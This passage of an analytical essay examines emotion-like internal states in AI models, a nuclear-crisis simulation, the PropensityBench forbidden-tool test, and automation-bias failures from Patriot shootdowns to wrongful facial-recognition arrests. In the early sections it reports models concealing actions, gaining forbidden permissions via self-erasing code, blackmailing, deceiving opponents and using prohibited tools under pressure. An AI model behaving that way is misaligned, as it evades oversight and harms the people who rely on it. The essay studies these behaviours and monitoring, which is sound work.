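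Peiris's best evidence is that paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive actions. Paranoia is an unpleasant emotion and perfectionism is a character trait, but both belong in situations that call for care. She also points to a session in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as the model failed and dropped when it settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong final proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong answer would be odd if the vectors were emotions, but makes sense if they track the situation of having finished.

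That last argument is weak because people are often satisfied with wrong answers, especially when they have stopped checking. People can also hide desperation or act on it in an orderly way, so cheating without visible distress is weaker evidence against an emotion than Peiris suggests.

The two readings also overlap more than Goldenberg allows. She says that a main function of emotion is interpreting situations, and fear in people is partly a judgment that something is dangerous. If an internal state tracks whether options are running out and makes extreme measures more likely as they do, it does much of what desperation does in a person, whatever it is called. The essay *When emotion descriptors fail* discusses the Tylenol example, where the fear vectors rose with the dose while the user felt fine. It suggests that the vectors may help the model assess risk and that human names for them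 can mislead.

The dispute still matters for monitoring. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of bad behaviour. If Peiris is right, such a monitor would miss any dangerous situation that people do not usually describe in emotional terms.

As a test, Peiris proposes that Anthropic read the emotion vectors in episodes it has already recorded, in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that then erased itself. In another, it widened the margin of error on an answer to make the answer look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from the model's activity without starting from a list of emotions. Features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active. If the emotion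 vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, then what matters for safety lies outside the emotions.

The test would be useful for showing whether an emotion monitor can catch concealment. It would not show that the "desperate" vector represents something other than desperation in the coding tasks, because an agent could be desperate on one occasion and coldly deceptive on another. Her proposal for the coding tasks addresses that question more directly. If features for cheating become active before or alongside "desperate", the desperation may be a by-product, though timing alone would not prove it. A better experiment would change the representation of the situation while holding the emotion vector steady, then do the opposite, and compare the effects on behaviour.

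### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Threats and deadlines can also change a model's behaviour without any steering. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

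In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, including accommodation and withdrawal. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

Deadlines reversed which models won. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

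| | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore it, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear strike on the 19th, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited". One of the simulation's random accidents turned the strike into all-out war.

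GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models. If its six wins had fallen at random among them, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 6% of the time. The change in how it played is more convincing than the change in how often it won. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the other details of those scenarios. He thinks the deadlines explain the shift because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

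A calm player might have done the same, so this was not necessarily panic. When a game has a final turn, the losing side has little to lose by gambling, and nobody can retaliate afterwards. Even a calm ice hockey coach will replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker when the team is a goal down in the last minute. Payne did not report measurements of the models' internal activity, so we cannot tell from his results whether this was desperation or sensible gambling. The models were also playing characters, since their instructions gave the leaders personalities, and one leader was known for being unpredictable.

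Payne's study also had no human comparison group. People might refuse to concede anything too, in a game where surrender means losing and nobody really dies. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those experts did not play his game. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. The games do show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. GPT-5.2 seemed almost too peaceful in games without deadlines, but not in games with them.

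### Forbidden tools and angry emails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, which gave 12 models 979 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the spread of AI systems beyond human control. In each task, the model had a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the error was not its fault.

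Increasingly senior people then put more and more pressure on the model over 12 messages. Depending on the version of the task, the messages were about time, money, the model's lack of resources, threats to replace it, offers of more power, or its low chance of being caught. A deadline might shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The run ended when the model used the harmful tool or after the last message.

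| | Used the harmful tool before any pressure | Used it by the end of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

When the researchers asked whether using the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so misunderstanding the rules does not explain why they used it. Some patients in the Iowa Gambling Task also acted against what they knew. The models often justified using the tool by citing the importance of the task, and sometimes by citing the pressure itself. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents facing deadlines and tight budgets also justify their safety violations, describing them as compromises that the user needs.

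The figures overstate what pressure did, however. The final score counts a model as failing if it used the harmful tool at any point, so the score can only rise as the run goes on. Each new message also brought up to 12 more turns in which to try things, with a safe tool that never worked. Suppose that the messages had no effect and that a model which had not yet failed had a constant 3.5% chance of failing in each round. Starting from 18.6%, the total after 12 more rounds would be:

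1 − (1 − 0.186) × (1 − 0.035)¹² ≈ 0.47

That matches the average in the table almost exactly. Pressure probably did matter, given the models' own explanations and the large differences between models, but some of the increase must come from giving them more chances.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that much of the misuse, more than 90% for some models, came immediately after a message. This doesn't conclusively show that the messages caused the misuse, because a model that gives up early in each round, as GPT-4o often did, acts mostly right after a message whether or not the message affects it.

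The study has no control group of identical runs with equally frequent but neutral messages. A newer test, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), does include a matched control group. It puts agents in a simulated economy where breaking the rules is profitable, and divides the share of pressured runs that stay within the rules by the share of control runs that do. If 76% of pressured runs and 95% of control runs complied, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio below one means that pressure increased violations. Having more time to misbehave cannot explain such a result, because both groups have the same amount of time.

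The name of the harmful tool could matter more than the pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini's rate of harmful tool use rose from 7.8% to 15.8% as the messages continued, but it reached 59.3% when the researchers gave the tool an innocent-sounding name, even though the warnings about the damage stayed the same. This looks more like a failure to scrutinize tools that seem harmless than like panic, and making the model calmer might do nothing about it.

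### What would settle the question

None of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything. But the version of Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test did have emotions in the functional sense, since steering it toward desperation made it act more desperately and steering it toward calm stopped the blackmail. We therefore can't assume that an agent will stay composed under pressure because it is software. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that many people on social media accused Anthropic of treating a machine as a person, but the steering results are the same whatever the vectors are called.

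Goldenberg argues for a stricter definition, in which an emotion also reorganises processing across many systems at once. Fear, for example, changes what a person notices and remembers while preparing them to run. Zare points out that nobody has yet shown such coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act in models. Researchers could look for them by steering one emotion and measuring all three in the same task. They could also reword a situation without changing its meaning and see whether the same emotions appear. If the vectors passed these tests and still predicted behaviour when researchers held the representation of the situation constant, Peiris's reading would be much weaker.

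To compare models with people, researchers would need to give both the same tasks, with and without pressure. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues varied the pressure on police officers by switching a cannon on and off. If a greater threat made people more likely to shoot but not the model, the model would be calm in the sense that matters to Arkin, whatever its vectors looked like.

Steering experiments alone cannot show whether it is safe to train models to be calm. Steering adds one vector to a finished model, whereas training changes many things at once. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during training, so a vector that reduces blackmail in one version may do something else in the next. Anthropic also warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying state in place and teach the model to hide it. The orderly cheating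 in Sonnet 4.5 shows that a state can already drive behaviour without appearing in the text.

A proper trial would compare three copies of one model: one trained to be calm, one trained to deliberate, and one left unchanged. All three would take the same tests, including impossible tasks and threats of replacement, where calm has helped, and ordinary tasks with a destructive shortcut, where calm has done harm. The testers would record each copy's actions, deliberation time and internal activity, and run a neutral version of every task for comparison. Calm training would count as safe only if the calm copy cheated and blackmailed less without deleting more files, and if its "desperate" vector stayed low when it failed, rather than rising while its writing stayed calm.

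## Do people catch the mistakes of a machine that never panics?

An agent's mistakes do less harm if somebody catches them in time, and most organisations that use automated systems promise that somebody will, such as an officer who approves the target or a detective who checks the match. Automation bias makes that promise hard to keep. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when a scanner flags a car and the guard arrests the driver although the boot is plainly empty. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

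Driver-assistance software shows how easily the second kind happens. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not brake. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, so he was not simply waiting for a warning.

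### Why a better machine is harder to check

People often have good reason to defer to a reliable machine, but if they always defer, they won't catch its mistakes. Suppose a scanner is right about 99% of cars, a guard judging alone is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 10.8% of cars (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90), and the scanner will be right in about 92% of those disagreements. A guard who always defers to the scanner will be wrong about 1% of cars rather than 10%, but he will never correct the scanner, so his own checks add nothing.

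To do better, the guard has to know which disagreements are the exceptions, and he gets little practice at that with a reliable machine. If it errs once in 1,000 cases and he reviews 50 cases a day, he will encounter a mistake about once a month. He won't know about the ones he missed unless somebody tells him.

Speed also makes mistakes harder to catch, because a fast system either leaves less time for each decision or produces more decisions to review. Someone with 200 alerts to review in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks, and may need longer than that just to find a second source of information.

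Confident output removes a clue people normally use to catch mistakes. A nervous colleague hesitates or his voice changes, and a listener may ask what is wrong. A confidence score of 0.97 looks the same on a screen whether the camera lens is clean or dirty. A system reports its uncertainty only if its designers build that in, and the reported uncertainty may be wrong.

### Experiments with flawed advice

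*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment on whether people catch a machine's mistakes. Students did a simulated flight task in which they had to watch a set of gauges while doing other work. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid was usually right but the gauges were always right.

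When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The gap between 59% and 97% covers only the events that the aid missed, so it does not show an aid's overall effect. Suppose that people respond to every event that an aid flags and to 59% of the rest. With an aid that flags 95% of events, they would respond to about 98% of all events, slightly more than the 97% they manage alone. With one that flags 90%, they would respond to about 96%, slightly fewer than without an aid. An aid would therefore have to flag roughly 93% of events just to match people working alone, before counting any harm from wrong recommendations.

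Professionals make these errors too, not just students in a laboratory. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested a much larger group, about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The study also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

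People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The AI's supposed competence, the difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also mattered. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not carry over to trained air-defence crews. They suggest that a short introduction to a system could be worse than none if it leaves people familiar with the system but unaware of how it fails.

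Longer training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

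That average covers all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the groups differed by about 28 points on the three flawed ones. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some of that gap may be help the first group missed, and only the rest is harm from believing bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated these effects.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

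The Patriot air-defence system can shoot down aircraft as well as missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). The three airmen on board died.

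John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote that article and later gave a fuller account. In the first shootdown, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed and that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

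Commanders then wanted a second look before anything fired, and the precaution they chose contributed to the next accident. As Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, tells it:

1. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.
2. Electromagnetic interference created a false track on the radar, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
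3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for an attack.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
5. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

Hawley doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

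His team blamed automation bias, among other things, which fits the Tornado shootdown well but the Hornet shootdown less well. The director in the Hornet case believed in a missile that did not exist, but he wanted to wait, and he either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. A more sceptical director could have made the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that an operator confirmed the firing in some of the Patriot incidents. If Hawley is right, the Hornet was not one of them, so the two shootdowns probably involved different failures of supervision.

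The 18% figure is the share of firings that hit friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft that the system misjudged. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over a region with some 60 Patriot units, so the system may have had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. And with only 11 firings, chance could have produced two hits on friendly aircraft if the long-run share were anywhere from about 2% to about 52%.

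### Twenty-three hours of boredom

Automation had not removed panic from the battery. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Like Bainbridge, Hawley thinks people can't stay alert for so long or take over well at a moment's notice. He argued this in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army complacent, and it then cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything.

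The Army's own board criticised training that relied on rote drills. A crew can learn a drill perfectly and still not know when the system is likely to be wrong. According to Hawley, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one, because the crew at the console isn't exercising judgment.

The Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews still moved to other jobs before becoming expert. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script. His evidence comes from long experience with a single system, and he had been warning about it for years, so he was hardly neutral. The Army's board, which had no earlier prediction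 to defend, reached much the same view of the training.

### How the Navy ran a similar system

The Navy's Aegis system can also identify targets and fire by itself while a person supervises. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because the Army and the Navy gave people different roles in operating similar technology.

| | Army Patriot before 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Official guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, even when the system could do it |
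| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that the identification equipment may be faulty |
| Best-known disaster | The system misclassified friendly aircraft and people did not stop it | The crew of the USS *Vincennes* did not use correct data on their own screens |

Giving human judgment priority over the machine changed the kind of disaster the Navy was exposed to, but did not prevent disasters. A crew that expects the machine to be wrong is less likely to accept a false missile track, but also more likely to disregard a correct altitude reading.

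The comparison is only suggestive, because ships and land batteries face different threats and each service had only one or two famous disasters. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it may reflect lessons the Navy learned from that case.

A more recent accident also suggests the Navy may not have solved the problem. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two Super Hornets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, Task & Purpose reports. One crew ejected before the missile destroyed their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

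Investigators found poor tracking, identification failures, badly aligned data networks and a tired crew, according to RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain*. They still held the captain responsible. The Washington Times (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture.

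The first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed that a supposed missile was marked as friendly on the display. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the news then spread through command channels. The officer was not under the same pressure to defend the ship. Someone away from the console may notice an error more easily, but in this case the warning came too late to save the first jet.

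### A false report about a Chinese ship

Language models can introduce errors much earlier, before anyone is looking at a weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring, during the war with Iran, after an intelligence report claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

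The story comes from four unnamed people. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

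The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's judgment of how China would have responded.

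If the account is accurate, the analyst made an error of commission, and the second use of AI made it harder for others to notice. Readers would have had reason to question a rough note that read "the chatbot thinks this is centrifuge equipment." The finished report looked like any other, so they may well have assumed someone had already checked it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, found the story believable but not entirely new. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that there were always bad intelligence officers who failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

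The story is also an example of people catching a machine's mistake. They seem to have caught it by going back to the raw intelligence, which the officers who only read the report had not done. But they did so only when the boarding was about to begin, which is less reassuring. Nobody outside the military knows how many other such reports officials checked or left unchecked.

### The school in Minab

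On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

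AI's role remains in dispute. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, and had not published it by late October. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system made by Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg based its account of the causes on officials involved in the unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells that account, but its headline overstates AI's role. The article lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts alongside too much reliance on AI.

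David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, an officer who approves a strike using the same old images that led to the recommendation has no better chance than the software of noticing a school. He needs a newer image or somebody who knows the town. The Decoder reports that the military missed an existing note identifying one of its targets as a school.

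Maven helped the military strike 1,000 targets that day, according to Keating. That is one every 86 seconds, though this isn't the time spent on each target, since many people would have been working at once and some of the preparation presumably took place before the war. Even so, the pace makes it hard to believe that experienced analysts examined every target afresh. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the LA Times that there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

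*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional event in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The military's response has included more automation. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This check could catch an outdated image that a tired analyst would miss, but it will help less if it draws on the same outdated database.

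### Twenty seconds for each name

If the reports on Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli army, are accurate, the human check on its targets could hardly have worked. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. They also said the army used the system even though officers had checked a sample and found about 10% of its identifications wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and acted as a "rubber stamp", mainly confirming that the person was a man.

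The Israeli military disputed this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. There is no public record of the reviews to show which account is right or how many officers worked the way the six described.

If the officers are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. Checking a target's sex will catch the error when the system has picked a woman, but not when it has picked a plumber with the same name as a militant. An alert and sceptical reviewer could still miss nearly all the errors, because his superiors had told him to look for the wrong thing. By the officers' account, the army knew the approximate error rate and its commanders chose to accept it, and more vigilant reviewers would not have changed that decision.

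### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

Police departments usually say that a facial-recognition match is only a lead. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. Several people had handled the case by then. A state police examiner had run a blurred image from the shop's camera through the software and sent Detroit a possible match, with a warning that it was not a positive identification. A detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six, and a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft picked him out. A magistrate then approved the warrant, and Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

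The four human checks on the machine were not independent. Facial-recognition software searches for people who look like the suspect, so an innocent person it finds will usually resemble him. A witness who then picks that person from a line-up is partly repeating the software's mistake, but the match and the identification look to a magistrate like two separate pieces of evidence.

Police should have caught some of these mistakes from other details. New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) in 2025 after a match and a witness's identification, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Phone records placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The detectives could have caught the mistake without any expertise in AI by comparing his height with the witness's description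 and checking his alibi.

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* counted at least eight known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial-recognition matches. It found that police had often skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. Eight is small next to the many thousands of searches police run, but it includes only mistakes that came to light. These cases also don't show how often detectives reject a bad match, because when they do, no one is arrested and no reporter hears about it. To find out, departments would have to record every match, what the detective did with it, and how the case ended.

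### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. An AI system that scans the school's camera feeds for guns flagged the empty Doritos bag he was holding. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

Several people had handled the alert:

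- Reviewers at Omnilert, the company that supplies the system, looked at the image and passed it on. The company said that the object had looked like a gun.
- The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it.
- The principal, who had not realised that they had cancelled it, reported the matter to the school's police officer.
- That officer called the local precinct, which sent the patrol cars.

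The first reviewers appear to have made an error of commission, although a person who saw only that image might have made the same mistake without a prompt. The second reviewers got it right, but their correction did not reach the principal, so automation bias explains little of what happened next. She acted on an alert from people and a system she had reason to trust, and the officers acted on a call from a colleague.

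The district's superintendent said the system had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for people to check. That is true, but an alert about a gun is frightening, and each person who received this one had a strong reason to pass it on quickly. People could die if a real alert is delayed, whereas a false alarm normally causes only some embarrassment. In this case, Allen had several guns pointed at him. A detector without emotions can still frighten people into passing on a false alarm, so a cancellation has to reach them at least as fast as the alarm does.

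### People also trust people

Defenders of these systems can fairly say that people followed bad advice long before computers gave it. The false F-14 report on the *Vincennes* spread from person to person, and a magistrate may trust a detective as readily as a detective trusts software. Horowitz and Kahn included advice from a human analyst in their experiment because it is misleading to call all reliance on a machine "automation bias" if people rely just as much on a colleague.

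People also ignore machines that are right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Hawley worries about air defence operators who trust the automation too little. If dozens of missiles arrive together and the crew insists on considering each one, some will get through. Petrov was right to doubt the Soviet warning system, but the same doubt would have been a mistake during a real attack.

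The reply is correct, but there are reasons to think that trust in machines can be especially persistent. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office reported money missing from hundreds of branches, and Kahn and colleagues put the number of sub-postmasters wrongly prosecuted at 736. Those responsible trusted the computer's records over the word of the people who ran the branches, although this meant believing that hundreds of apparently honest people had turned to theft. The software was not AI, and managers had other motives for defending it, such as avoiding the cost and embarrassment of admitting a fault, but the case is still a striking example of people trusting a machine more than their colleagues.

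A colleague can also be easier to question than a chatbot. An officer can ask an analyst where a claim came from and notice if the answer is vague. A chatbot may respond to the same question with a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the claim.

### The error rates that would decide it

Few of the real cases include the figure that matters most, which is how many mistakes remain after a person has reviewed the machine's output. This depends on two habits of the reviewer:

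joint errors = machine errors left uncorrected + correct outputs wrongly overruled

Suppose a machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a person working alone would be wrong in 100. The table shows some possible results of combining the two.

| Reviewer | Machine errors left uncorrected | Correct outputs wrongly overruled | Joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Corrects 40% of errors and overrules 2% of correct outputs | 30 | 19 | 49 |
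| Corrects 60% of errors and overrules 1% of correct outputs | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| Corrects 80% of errors and overrules 10% of correct outputs | 10 | 95 | 105 |

The most suspicious reviewer catches the most machine errors but has the worst overall result, because the machine is usually right and the reviewer overrules too many of its correct outputs. Telling people to be more sceptical could therefore do harm unless they also get better at recognising when the machine is wrong. The totals count all errors equally, which would be a mistake at a checkpoint, where overruling a correct decision to hold fire can kill someone and overruling a correct decision to search a car may let a bomb through.

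*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This counts against the arrangement that Bainbridge criticised, in which people supervise a machine that outperforms them. But an average over many tasks is weak evidence about the rare, disastrous errors that armies most want a human to catch.

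For weapons or policing, a good test would give the same cases, with known answers, to the machine alone, to trained people alone, and to trained people reviewing the machine's output. Another group would get the same advice but be told it came from a human colleague. If this group followed bad advice just as often, the problem would be deference to advice in general, not to machines in particular. The testers would run each condition with and without severe time pressure, and count wrongful attacks separately from missed threats.

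The machine's errors would also have to be about as rare as they are in real use. The doctors in Pakistan saw a flawed recommendation in every second case, which might have made some of them suspicious. A reviewer who sees one in 1,000 cases has less reason to stay alert, but at that rate researchers would need about 100,000 cases to observe 100 mistakes. Airports get around this problem with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts and records whether the screener notices. An army could do the same with false tracks on a training network, and a police force could use photographs of people it already knows to be innocent.

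## Does an agent without fear or doubt stop when its instructions are wrong?

Supervisors miss many of a machine's mistakes, so it would help if the machine stopped by itself when its instructions led to something its makers did not want. People sometimes do this. A clerk instructed to post the same letter to the same address 400 times will probably ask somebody about it before he has sent many. He may ask because he feels uneasy, but he also knows what letters are for, and a machine could know that without feeling uneasy.

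### Two ways to get the instructions wrong

Specification errors usually arise in one of two ways. Sometimes the makers measure a stand-in for what they want. Suppose an army wants to keep bombs out of a town and scores its checkpoint robot on the number of vehicles it searches. The robot would score highest by searching small, empty cars and waving through lorries, which take longer to search and can carry bigger bombs. In other cases the robot applies a rule in a situation the rule's writers did not foresee, as with the robot that fires on a speeding ambulance.

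Steady execution causes neither error, but it affects how much harm follows:

total harm = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until the agent stops

A tired or embarrassed person slows down and may ask a question, which can end the task, whereas a machine continues at full speed. The ambulance robot doesn't detect that its result is absurd, because the result meets its own measure of success. Adding Simon's interrupt mechanism would not be enough to fix this, because designers have to specify what triggers an interrupt, and the robot's designers never thought of ambulances.

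### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades that cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The fault was in a router, a program that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares.

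1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
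4. On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

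To stop, the router needed the counter rather than fear. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. A human clerk doing the same job could also have stopped without feeling anxious, because he would have remembered buying the shares.

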